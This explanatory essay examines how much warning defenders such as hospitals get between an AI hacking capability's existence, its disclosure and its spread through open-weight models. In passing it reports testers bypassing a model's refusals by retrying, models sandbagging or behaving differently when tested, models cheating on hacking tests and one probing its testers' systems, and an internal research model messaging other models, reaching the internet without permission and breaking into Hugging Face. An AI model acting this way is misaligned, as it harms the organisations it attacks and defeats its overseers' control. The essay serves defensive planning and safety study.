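# When defenders learn of an AI capability versus when the capability exists

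## What is the window for adaptation, and when could it begin?

Some AI capabilities, such as finding software flaws and imitating human voices, are useful to criminals and terrorists as well as to everyone else. They usually appear first in the models of a few companies, and months or years later in models that anyone can run. Researchers and officials often describe this interval as a window for adaptation, during which society can prepare. The window closes when people who intend harm can use the capability and nobody is in a position to stop them. When the window opens is less settled, and a later opening leaves defenders less time.

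In a hypothetical case, a company trains a model in January that can find serious flaws in software, and its engineers notice this during testing. The company starts selling the model in April. In October a rival publishes an equally capable model that anyone can download. In December police investigating a theft of patient records find that the thieves used AI to break in, the first such crime on record. A hospital with a small security team, a lot of old equipment and a long list of repairs would have had nine months to prepare for the October release if it had started in January, but nobody outside the company knew then that there was anything to prepare for. If the hospital started only after the police finding in December, it would already be two months late.

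### Why a dangerous capability spreads

The company in this story has a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable AI models at the time. The model is also closed, so customers can reach it only through the developer, who can watch for misuse, cut people off or withdraw the model altogether. The October model is open-weight. Its maker has published the parameters, the numbers set in training that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can download it, change it and run it in private, and nobody can recall the copies. A downloaded model may still refuse some harmful requests, but those refusals are weak protection. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models, gave hacking tasks to DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (UK AISI, July 2026) reports that the model occasionally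 refused, and that the testers got past this by trying again a few times.

Reaching a given level of AI capability is expensive at first but gets cheaper every year. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites both figures, along with an estimate that 29 organisations had by then trained 56 models with more computing than GPT-3 used.

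Running a model gets cheaper too. UK AISI compared two models on tasks that both solved every time. Anthropic's closed Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task at advertised prices, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, cost 28 cents. The hardware requirements also fall. The research group Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year or less. In hacking ability, open-weight models now trail closed ones by roughly half a year. UK AISI put the delay at four to seven months in July 2026, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running collection of its measurements, put it at six to seven months in October.

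The window ends when a capability becomes widely available, meaning that many actors can use it without effective safeguards. The publication of a model's weights marks that point only roughly. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026 and recommends running it on at least 64 specialised chips. Commey (2026) points out in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that a model can be downloadable but far from usable for anyone without the necessary equipment. Some attackers, however, don't have to wait for publication. A state agency or a rich criminal group may steal the weights, buy access through an intermediary, or train a copy on a closed model's answers.

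### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a former OpenAI board member, named the window in April 2025 in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She was responding to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous models away from malicious actors by tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights and building in safeguards. Toner accepted the danger but thought this could not work as a long-term plan.

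Her reason depends on a distinction between two kinds of policy target. One is the frontier, which keeps moving. A government that wants to know how close the leading companies are to human-level AI can watch the largest and most expensive systems, and there will never be many of them. The other is a fixed capability, which gets cheaper to reach over time. If the worry is a model good enough to help a novice attack the power grid, restricting the biggest computing clusters works for a while, but then the authorities have to restrict smaller clusters and eventually gaming computers. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year, until inspectors had to worry about the traces in anyone's soil.

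Because the capability will spread, Toner proposes treating the gap between frontier models and widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer", a limited period "when we know what bad actors will soon be able to use AI for", and using that time to build defences. Her suggestions include training operators of critical infrastructure, screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment.

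The words "we know" make the buffer depend on what people have learned as well as on what models can do. Without them, it would run from the date one company's model could do something to the date everyone's could. Toner evidently takes this condition seriously, because she says a buffer can be lengthened either by delaying wide availability or by getting better at forecasting specific dangerous capabilities. Better forecasting can lengthen the buffer only if it starts when somebody learns what is coming, rather than when the capability first exists. A good forecast could therefore start the buffer before any model has the capability, and Toner thought one biological threat could already be clearly forecast.

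In a later interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, she defined the buffer more explicitly as the time between when "we know" that a capability will become very accessible and when it does. The forecast has to be specific, so "Bioweapons, something something", as she put it, does not qualify. Others have moved the starting point without saying so. In the summary of *Helen Toner*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution about the same idea, the buffer starts when a capability is "first demonstrated". These starting points fall on different dates in the invented case, because the engineers saw a demonstration in January, when the hospital knew nothing.

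Toner's "we" leaves open who has to know. A more exact term is the notice date, the date on which a given defender has information specific and credible enough to act on. A window that starts on that date has no single length, because the date differs between defenders. It is also hard to measure, whereas release dates are public. These are good reasons to keep measuring the lag between releases, but that lag doesn't show how much time a hospital has to adapt.

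Defenders may also get no buffer. Toner herself mentions that someone could invent a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. The capability would then be widely available as soon as anyone learned of it.

### What defenders do with the time

Bernardi and colleagues define societal adaptation as adjusting the rest of society to reduce the damage an AI capability does, while "holding fixed which AI capabilities are created and how they diffuse". Refusals built into a model and delayed releases therefore don't count as adaptation. Their running example is a criminal who uses a model to write convincing emails that trick a company's staff into giving up access. The company can discourage the attempt by making its staff's names and addresses harder to find. It can train people to spot the emails and limit who may open sensitive files, so that the attempt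 fails. It can also plan for a successful attack, for instance by keeping some false documents on its servers to mislead thieves.

None of this happens by itself, or not enough of it. Bernardi and colleagues describe a cycle that a society has to keep repeating:

1. identify, forecast and assess the risks that advanced AI introduces or makes worse;
2. identify and assess possible responses;
3. put the suitable ones in place and measure whether they work.

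Defenders can begin adapting to an AI capability only once they learn of it, and the earlier they do, the more of the adaptation cycle they can complete before the capability spreads. Two American research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, funded work on hardening infrastructure because they expected AI tools for finding software flaws to spread. Knowing about a threat is not enough, though, as societies took decades to act against smoking after its harms were widely understood.

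The paper also lists the stages at which useful information can arise. Before development, it can come from registers of large training runs and reports on developers' use of computing power. Before deployment, it can come from tests of the finished model. Data on how people use the model come next, followed by reports of incidents. The possible starting points for the window come from roughly the same sequence, except that a forecast made before training has no fixed date to count from.

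### Four dates from which to count

The window could begin as early as internal training, at some point during which the capability comes to exist. People who worry about model theft, or about what a developer does with its own unreleased models, have reason to count from then because harm can occur before release. In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. According to Commey's summary, OpenAI's investigation identified the main driver as an internal research model that OpenAI had been running with reduced safeguards in tests of hacking ability.

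Public release has the advantage that nearly everyone can agree on the date, and it is the first day an ordinary defender can try the model. UK AISI measures its four to seven months from one release date to another. But "release" can refer to several events. OpenAI published the largest version of GPT-2 264 days after announcing the model, and Moonshot opened Kimi K3 to customers eleven days before it published the weights. Commey recommends recording when the model is announced, when the hosted service opens, when the weights are published and when a particular actor can run the model.

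The argument for counting the adaptation window from the publication of evaluation results is that a hospital can learn from them what attackers will be able to do, while a launch announcement may reveal little about this. The results may come from the developer, in the system card that reports a model's tests and safeguards, or from outsiders. In July 2026, UK AISI and its American counterpart CAISI tested Kimi K3's hacking ability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed the model significantly below the most recent frontier models. This gave defenders useful and mildly reassuring notice before the model's weights were available to download.

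The first observed abuse is the first harmful use that someone has detected, linked to AI and reported publicly. Defenders who wait for it know the threat is real, whereas a school or clinic that acts on a forecast may spend its small budget on a threat that never comes. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argue that governments need a stronger justification for restricting AI companies over anticipated harms than over demonstrated ones. But they want preparation to start now, with investment in the defences of hospitals, schools and power grids, because open-weight models are only months behind.

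### Who learns when

None of these dates is when everyone learns of a capability. The developer learns first, if it runs the right tests. Governments tend to learn much later. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*, AI companies usually learn of serious risks long before governments and international organisations can respond. A government with its own testing institute can shorten that delay if it gets early access to a model.

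Selected partners are outsiders to whom a developer gives early access. In April 2026 Anthropic gave access to Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model with unusual skill at finding software flaws, to launch partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations. It called this a head start for defenders. Most of the named partners were large firms, which tend to have security departments able to use a new model. When Anthropic later added about 150 organisations, it acknowledged that power, water and healthcare had not been well represented in the original group. UK AISI adds a similar qualification, describing the lag as a window for defenders "with access to the most capable closed systems".

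Large firms outside such a programme can at least read the system card and pay someone to interpret it. Scott Dresen, the security chief of Corewell Health, a hospital group in Michigan, told Becker's Hospital Review (*Health systems push to be ‘at the table’ on Anthropic’s Mythos*) that his organisation was already assuming these capabilities would become broadly accessible. Small organisations mostly depend on others to pass the news along. Quartz (2026) reported that big American banks with access to Mythos shared what it found with community and regional banks that lacked access. Hospitals can get such news from Health-ISAC, which circulates warnings about threats to the health sector. Its bulletin *Claude Mythos and its Health Sector Implications*, published on 12 May 2026, projected that such tools would spread worldwide by late 2026.

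Small organisations are also often slower to act on a warning. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI observes that a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. The public is in an even worse position, because most people will hear of a capability through the news, perhaps only after a crime, and much of their protection consists of software updates that better-informed people must first write.

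## How much of the lag can defenders use?

The time that each defender has is easier to work out if every event has a letter:

- C: the capability comes to exist in a frontier model.
- K: the developer knows that the model has it.
- R: the developer releases the model to the public.
- E: somebody publishes an evaluation of the capability.
- W: the capability becomes widely available.
- O: somebody publicly reports the first abuse.

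The nominal lag is W − R. It depends only on the models, so it is the same for a bank, a hospital and a ministry. The usable window is W − N, where N is the notice date of one particular defender. That defender also needs some preparation time, P, to put a defence in place, and subtracting it gives the margin:

margin = W − N − P

A positive margin is spare time. A negative one is the period during which attackers have the capability and the defender isn't ready.

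Nobody can use the time between C, when the capability first exists, and K, when the developer discovers it. Notice can't begin before K because even the developer doesn't yet know about the capability.

### A worked example

This version of the hospital example uses slightly different dates, counted in months from public release, so R is 0. The developer learns of the capability two months before release. A testing institute publishes its evaluation one month after release. An equally capable open-weight model comes out in month 6, which for simplicity counts as wide availability. Police report the first crime in month 8. Once the hospital learns of the capability, it needs five months to find its most exposed equipment, get the money, and replace or disconnect that equipment.

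| The hospital hears when | Month | Usable window (W − N) | Margin (W − N − P) |
|---|---|---|---|
| the developer knows (K) | −2 | 8 months | 3 months |
| the model goes on sale (R) | 0 | 6 months | 1 month |
| the evaluation appears (E) | 1 | 5 months | 0 |
| police report the crime (O) | 8 | −2 months | −7 months |

Only a hospital that the developer tells immediately gets the full eight months. A hospital that starts on release day finishes a month before the open-weight model comes out, but it would have to infer the danger from a product launch. If it starts when the evaluation is published, it finishes on the day the open-weight model comes out, and one late delivery would leave it exposed. If it waits for a police warning, it is ready in month 13, seven months after attackers could first download the model.

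By the same arithmetic, the hospital has to hear about the capability by W − P, which is month 1, to finish on time.

Serious abuse can come before wide availability, for instance when a criminal group steals a closed model's weights or finds a way past its safeguards. The date of the abuse then replaces W, because a defence that arrives after the attack is late even if few other people have the capability yet. If thieves had used the model against hospitals in month 4, and police had worked out only in month 8 that AI was involved, the four windows would have shrunk to 6, 4, 3 and −4 months. The margins would have shrunk to 1, −1, −2 and −9 months, so only the hospital that heard from the developer would have been ready.

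### Why a short lag makes late notice worse

The usable window is also the nominal lag minus the delay in hearing about the capability:

W − N = (W − R) − (N − R)

A defender who learns of a capability one month after release loses a tenth of a ten-month lag, a sixth of a six-month lag and a quarter of a four-month lag. Preparation time also stays the same when the lag shrinks. A hospital that needs five months to prepare and learns of the capability one month after release has four months to spare if the lag is ten months and none if it is six. If the lag is four months, the hospital is exposed for two months.

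When a defender learns of a capability before its release, N − R is negative and the usable window is longer than the lag. Two months of early warning turn a six-month lag into eight months of usable time and a four-month lag into six. The nominal lag doesn't include those two months, which add proportionally more time when the lag is short.

### Measuring the lag in hacking ability

Researchers can't observe wide availability directly, so they look for an open-weight model that performs as well as an earlier closed model and count the time between the two releases. UK AISI got its estimate of four to seven months by doing this mainly with GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026.

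Some of the evidence comes from 70 narrow tasks that test particular skills, such as cryptography or reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). Eighteen suit someone with a technical background and little security experience, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner and eight an expert with ten or more years in the field. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the words and word fragments a model reads and writes) per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both from February, which makes the lag four months. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

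UK AISI also tested models on simulated networks, which is closer to a real attack. One is a corporate network of about 20 machines, where a model has to complete a 32-step attack on its own. UK AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best closed models at hacking. The range "four to seven months" therefore combines two results for the leading open-weight model and isn't a margin of error. Other open-weight models can be further behind.

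UK AISI puts less weight on the network result, partly because it has only a few such simulations. The test also cannot show whether a model that stalls halfway lacks hacking skill or is bad at following a long plan. The simulated networks have no defenders on watch and no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI also made no special effort at elicitation (using prompting, tools and further training to find out what a model can do) with the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly, and the real lag may be a little shorter.

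Similar internal tests had found a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. For the hospital in the example, which learns of the capability a month after release, the margin would shrink from between zero and four months in 2025 to between minus two and one month in 2026.

### Why the figures differ

Other measurements of the lag range from two to ten months. Epoch AI's general index, the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests), and Epoch has a separate index for hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports the hacking result. CAISI, UK AISI's American counterpart, tested one model on both general capability and hacking for its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), by the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka,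 uses an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. *How far behind are open models?*, from the people who run WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual programming tasks, compares 17 benchmarks. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives an older estimate based on other organisations' data.

| Source | Ability | Open-weight models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, trends report | general | models up to October 2025 | 4–8 months |
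| Epoch AI, May 2026 | general | the best available on each day, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | general | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | general | Kimi K3.1 Pro, at the release of its weights | 64 days |
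| *How far behind are open models?* | general | various, on public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | general | various, on private tests | 8–10 months |

Estimates of the lag differ partly because they measure different abilities. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from December 2025 overall and one from February 2026 in hacking, which means a shorter lag for hacking. Epoch AI found a longer lag for hacking than for general ability. Defenders therefore can't simply assume that the general lag applies to hacking, and the hacking lag is no guide to the lag in biology or voice imitation. UK AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its tests.

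Researchers also disagree about what counts as catching up. Epoch AI recalculates its scores many times from random resamples of the test results to account for uncertainty. It treats an open-weight model as level with a closed one if the open-weight model scores higher in at least 5 per cent of these recalculations. Under this generous standard, a model has caught up unless it is clearly worse. If Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have the higher score, its estimate of the lag would rise from four months to six. The generous standard is more useful to a defender who needs to know when attackers could plausibly have a capability, because it gives the earlier date.

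The figures also depend on the day the count stops. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November 2026, when the model was 64 days behind by Raschka's measure. On 3 December it was 93 days behind, although it had not changed and was still the best open-weight model. The 64 days correspond to W − R, the lag a defender would have experienced. The 93 days are the age of the best open-weight model's ability, which grows daily until a better open-weight model appears. Epoch AI's general figure averages over every day from 1 January to 28 May, so it includes these waits between releases.

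Epoch AI and UK AISI may appear to disagree on hacking mostly because they measure the lag to different dates. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch AI's hacking index, between GPT-5.4, from March, at 157 and GPT-5.5, from April, at 162. They describe these two models as the frontier of six to seven months ago, apparently counting back from October, when they were writing. But Z.ai had announced GLM-5.3 by the middle of August. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai then held back the weights for two weeks while security partners tested the model. At the end of August, roughly when the weights would have come out, GPT-5.4 was nearly six months old and GPT-5.5 a little over four. Both lags fall within UK AISI's range.

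This agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the two sets of results overlap. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the hacking index combines about fifteen benchmarks, including UK AISI's own tasks and simulated networks. Most of the fifteen measure exploit development, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. Finding the flaw is a separate skill, and Epoch AI knew of no benchmark for it that still challenged the best models. The lag for finding flaws could therefore be quite different. Mantell and Stewart add that some models' scores rest on only a few tests.

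Open-weight models tend to look better on public tests than on private ones. Developers can train models on public questions, deliberately or by accident. Z.ai placed its GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding. CAISI tested it on PortBench, a private benchmark in which models rewrite programs in another language, and it scored well below the older Opus 4.6. GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent on PortBench and GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent, but the two were only six points apart on a well-known public coding benchmark.

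The WeirdML group finds the same pattern across its 17 benchmarks and suspects the gap is even larger on real work. It also lists reasons why private tests might exaggerate the gap. Testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and the hosted versions sometimes perform worse. OpenAI also has access to most of the problems in FrontierMath, which the group counts as a private benchmark.

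Of these numbers, UK AISI's and CAISI's are the best guide for network defenders, because both organizations tested hacking directly and compared models at release.

### Release dates and withheld models

All of these measurements start from a closed model's release, not from the day the developer's staff first saw the capability. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If they did, the capability existed for longer than the measured lag, and anyone the developer told before release had more time than that.

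Withholding a model widens the gap between the nominal lag and the time defenders have. Suppose the developer in the example keeps its model back for five months and lets only a few partners use it. Public release moves from month 0 to month 5 and the open-weight model still comes out in month 6, so the nominal lag falls from six months to one, even though the capability has not spread any faster. A partner who heard in month −2 still has eight months. An outsider also has eight months if the developer published convincing evidence in month −2 and the outsider read it, but only one month if the developer kept quiet until release. If the developer held the model back until month 8, the open-weight model would come out first and the nominal lag would be minus two months.

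Epoch AI's general index has a similar problem, because it covers only models with enough public test results to earn a score. Leading companies sometimes withhold their best models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, so Epoch AI says its estimate of four months may understate the true gap. Whoever compiles an index must also decide whether a partial release counts. Epoch AI's hacking index includes Claude Mythos Preview under its April date, although only selected organisations could use it then. The index also has a separate, lower score for an early internal version of the same model. An outsider who compared release dates would not see that the model had improved inside the company before its partners received it.

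### Using a past lag to predict the next one

Defenders want to know when attackers will get the capabilities of today's best closed models, but none of the measurements shows this directly. *How far behind are open models?* separates two questions that are easy to confuse. The backward-looking question is how old closed models were when today's best open-weight model matched them. The forward-looking question is how long today's best closed model will keep its lead, which is unknown until an open-weight model catches up.

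OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, and DeepSeek R1 reached several of the same scores 4.3 months later, in January 2025. Nobody could measure this lag, W in the formula, until it had ended, so defenders can't calculate W − R in advance. They have to estimate W from earlier lags, which works only if the next capability spreads about as quickly as the last.

There was good reason to doubt that in July 2026. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had just made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had recorded, and UK AISI said it could not predict from its figures whether open-weight models would repeat them. Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5 in June, so a defender who still assumed a lag of four to seven months would have expected an open-weight equivalent between October and January.

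The estimate held up well. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Moonshot's model matched Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than the old ones. Moonshot released the model's weights in November, five months after Mythos 5 came out. UK AISI concludes that the gap has broadly held, though neither model could complete its hardest simulation. On Raschka's general index, the same open-weight model was only 64 days behind. A defender who relied on a general index would have expected it about three months too early, which is safer than expecting it too late.

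### Who can use the preparation time

The defenders UK AISI has in mind have access to the best closed models. They can run one against their own software to find the weaknesses that attackers will be able to find a few months later, and fix them first.

Most hospitals couldn't do this even with such access, because they didn't write the software they run and can't change it. They have to wait for suppliers, so a hospital's preparation time includes the supplier's. If a manufacturer of medical equipment takes three months to produce a fix and the hospital takes two to test and install it, the hospital's P is five months, of which it controls two. If the manufacturer hears on release day and starts at once, then with UK AISI's current lag of four to seven months, the hospital finishes between a month late and two months early. If the manufacturer takes a month to hear, then however alert the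 hospital is, the range becomes two months late to one month early.

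## How long can a capability exist before outsiders know of it?

The developer in the worked example learned what its model could do two months before release and could have told the hospital the same day. In real cases, the public has learned of a capability between one and about ten months after a developer had the model or method, and a model can have a capability for even longer without its developer noticing. The delay can have three parts: a period when nobody has found the capability, a period when the developer knows but says nothing, and a period after the announcement when outsiders still lack the detail they need to act.

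### Abilities that nobody has found

Engineers train a language model on text and then on tasks, without choosing each skill it gains, so someone has to test it to find out what it can do. How much they find depends on elicitation, the methods they use to draw out its abilities. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists common methods, such as prompting the model to split a task into steps, giving it a command line or internet access, taking the best of many answers, or having several copies criticise each other's work. UK AISI says such methods can improve performance as much as using five to twenty times more computing in training would. A model that people have tested only with plain questions may therefore be much more capable than it looks.

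Attackers can also do this work with little computing power. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) studied how far an adversary with limited computing power could improve an existing hacking agent, meaning a model set up to act on its own. The equivalent of eight hours on one H100, a common data-centre chip, raised the agent's score on a set of hacking puzzles by more than 40 per cent without outside help. At that rate, an agent that had solved 50 puzzles would now solve more than 70. Wei and colleagues conclude that auditors should test what an adversary could make of an agent, as well as the agent in its original form.

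The simplest form of elicitation is to let the model work for longer. Testers usually cap the number of tokens a model may use on a task, which keeps tests affordable and comparable. The cap made little difference when models got stuck early, but frontier models since November 2025 have made good use of 10 to 50 times the usual number of tokens. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the security company Irregular, reports that models solved about 8 per cent of the hacking tasks only when the cap rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. An attempt at the higher cap cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, which a criminal could easily afford.

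A July follow-up, UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, expresses the effect in human working time. It estimates how long a hacking task can be, measured by the hours a skilled person would need, before a model's success rate falls below 80 per cent. For the best models at the time, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased that limit from roughly two hours to 14.

That difference equals about a year of progress. UK AISI had earlier estimated, using the 2.5-million-token cap, that the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every 4.7 months. Getting from two hours to 14 takes 2.8 doublings, or 13 months. If the trend continued, a tester who kept to the cap would first record a 14-hour model more than a year after one existed. This is a rough extrapolation. The gap also appears to be growing, because newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones.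 UK AISI's comparison of open-weight and closed models on 70 narrow tasks used the same cap, so the lag between them could be different for an attacker who uses more tokens.

If a hacking capability can exist for a year before outsiders know of it, the same won't necessarily be true of a biology capability. Extra tokens help most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running an attack to see whether it succeeds. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model UK AISI tested stopped improving within its usual token budget.

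Later training can also bring out abilities a model already has. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) cites evidence that a model has most of its useful skills after pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns from large amounts of text. Given enough attempts at each problem, a model that has only been pretrained solves about as many problems as the version with further training, and sometimes more. The further training mainly helps the model reach the right answer in fewer attempts. In the paper's own experiments, models trained without human-provided answers did as well as models trained with them, or better, which would be hard to explain if the models hadn't already had the knowledge.

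Some training does add abilities, however. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) proposes that training elicits a capability if it makes the model more reliable at something it could already reach, and creates one if the model can afterwards reach behaviour that was previously out of its range. The training method alone doesn't show which has happened. Training by reward can just make existing behaviour more likely, although people tend to assume that it creates capabilities and that training on worked examples elicits them.

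A developer that wants a dependable product has more reason to care about reliability than a hacker does. A hacker who can see at once whether a break-in has worked can keep trying, so an ability that shows up once in a hundred attempts may be enough.

### Why a test gives only a minimum

A model that completes a hacking task without cheating can do it, but a model that fails may also be capable of it, because the tester may have allowed too few tokens, written a poor prompt or left out a tool that an attacker would have. UK AISI found that in one of its simulated network attacks, no model could finish with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a tester who stopped at 10 million would have recorded a failure every time.

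A test result is a lower bound on what a model can do. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) concludes that defenders must guard against more than the capabilities models have demonstrated, without knowing how much more. To rule out misuse, evaluators would have to be better than every potential attacker at finding ways to use the model, which is hard with a few weeks and a fixed budget.

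A test result is even weaker evidence if the model detects signs of a test. It may behave better than it would in ordinary use, or it may deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. The tester then can't tell whether a low score reflects inability or sandbagging. Larger budgets and better tools don't solve this problem, because the model can sandbag with those too.

Testers have some ways to check whether a model is deliberately underperforming. Before OpenAI released GPT-5, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had an AI system review the model's written reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), this helped it conclude that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming strategically. METR also gained confidence from OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions. Such a review works only as long as a model's written reasoning reveals whether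 it is underperforming on purpose.

Anthropic made a broader claim in its August 2026 risk report. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, Anthropic thinks that its models are unlikely to be able to secretly plan or act against its oversight, and that its assessments hold up even when models suspect a test. The blogger Zvi objects in *Anthropic Risk Report* that much of the evidence for this comes from tests. A model that was good at concealment might also be good at recognising tests, in which case the evidence would look just as reassuring. Zvi accepts that the claim is probably true for now. The dispute is mainly about whether models behave well, but the same doubt applies to tests of what they can do.

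Tests occasionally overstate what a model can do. UK AISI reported in July 2026 that models had cheated in its hacking tests, so testers need to check how a model passed before they count the pass. In one case the cheating was itself informative, because a model given a task that a setup error had made impossible ran code on an outside service to try to reach UK AISI's own testing systems.

### What "the capability exists" can mean as a date

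C, the date on which a capability comes to exist, is less definite than it looks in the formulas, because what a model can do depends on the user's money, skill and patience. A definition of C therefore has to specify all three. For a criminal group with a given budget, the capability exists from the day a developer finishes the first model that the group could get to do the job if it had access. A richer group reaches that point earlier than a poorer one, which may have to wait for the price of running models to fall.

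Nobody can observe this date as it passes. The first successful demonstration shows only that the capability existed by then. Researchers may later test the old model with better methods and find that it could have done the task all along, which moves C earlier. If later training gave the model the capability, C is the date of that training. For an open-weight model, the attacker's means include cheap extra training from the start, because anyone who downloads the model can do what Wei and colleagues did.

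While a closed model's capability goes undiscovered, defenders lose time they could have spent preparing. With an open-weight model, they can lose the whole window, as in Toner's example of a new technique that suddenly improves models already in circulation. C is useful mainly in retrospect, for measuring how much time defenders lost.

### What developers knew and hadn't said

OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it in March 2023. By November 2023, it had an early version, known as Q*, of o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. It released o1 ten months later, in September 2024. Both examples come from *How useful is the information you get*, a May 2026 post by Buck and Anders for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

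Outsiders can lose much of the time before a capability appears in an open-weight model, as happened with o1. The open-weight DeepSeek R1 followed 14 months after November 2023, and a defender who started at o1's release had only the last 4.3 of those months. The loss was probably less than the ten-month difference, since OpenAI's staff had an early form of the method in 2023 and not the finished model. For GPT-4, the loss was probably also less than the time between the end of pretraining and release, because OpenAI still had to examine the model after pretraining ended.

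In a more recent example, Anthropic published a risk report on 14 August 2026 that described an internal model called Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reports that staff used it heavily for coding, generating data and autonomous work. Anthropic said it had no plans to release the model and that it routinely trains exploratory versions it doesn't intend to release. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that the report covers the period up to 15 July. Model 2 was Anthropic's most capable model on that date, so anyone who learned of it from the report learned at least 30 days late.

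How much this mattered depends on how good Model 2 was, and the evidence is mixed. Anthropic called it "overall slightly more capable" than Mythos 5, which had been out since June. Zvi notes that Model 2 was 1.5 points ahead on the general index Anthropic uses, or about a month of progress, but thinks this understates the difference. On a test of how well a model could replace Anthropic's own researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent to Mythos 5's 50.3. The public model was probably a fair guide to the secret one for defenders preparing against general-purpose attackers, but a worse guide for anyone trying to predict how fast the next models would arrive.

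The schedule of these reports could cause longer delays. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). If a capability appears the day after one report's cut-off, outsiders won't read about it for four to seven months, which includes three to six months until the next cut-off and a month for publication. Open-weight models have recently taken the same time to match a released model at hacking, so a defender who relied on the reports alone could hear of a capability about when attackers got it. Developers can choose to publish sooner. Anthropic published test results for Mythos Preview one month after it began using the model internally.

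### Who knew what before the Hugging Face intrusion

An internal OpenAI research model mainly drove the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which also involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its earlier statements. The date of the June alert comes from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

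| Date in 2026 | Who learned or said what |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices a model in training leaving messages for others, and cases of models reaching the internet without permission. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI's on-call staff, who decide that the evaluation need not stop. |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident. The leaders in charge don't know the significance of the messages between models. |
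| 8 July | By this date OpenAI has told JFrog, a software supplier, about a flaw the models exploited in its product. |
| 10–13 July | The models find Hugging Face credentials and break into its systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing whose model was responsible. |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to the models' activity, and then to the link with Hugging Face. |
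| 21 July | OpenAI says publicly that its models were responsible. |
| 28 July | OpenAI adds that it never meant to release the main model. |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report. |

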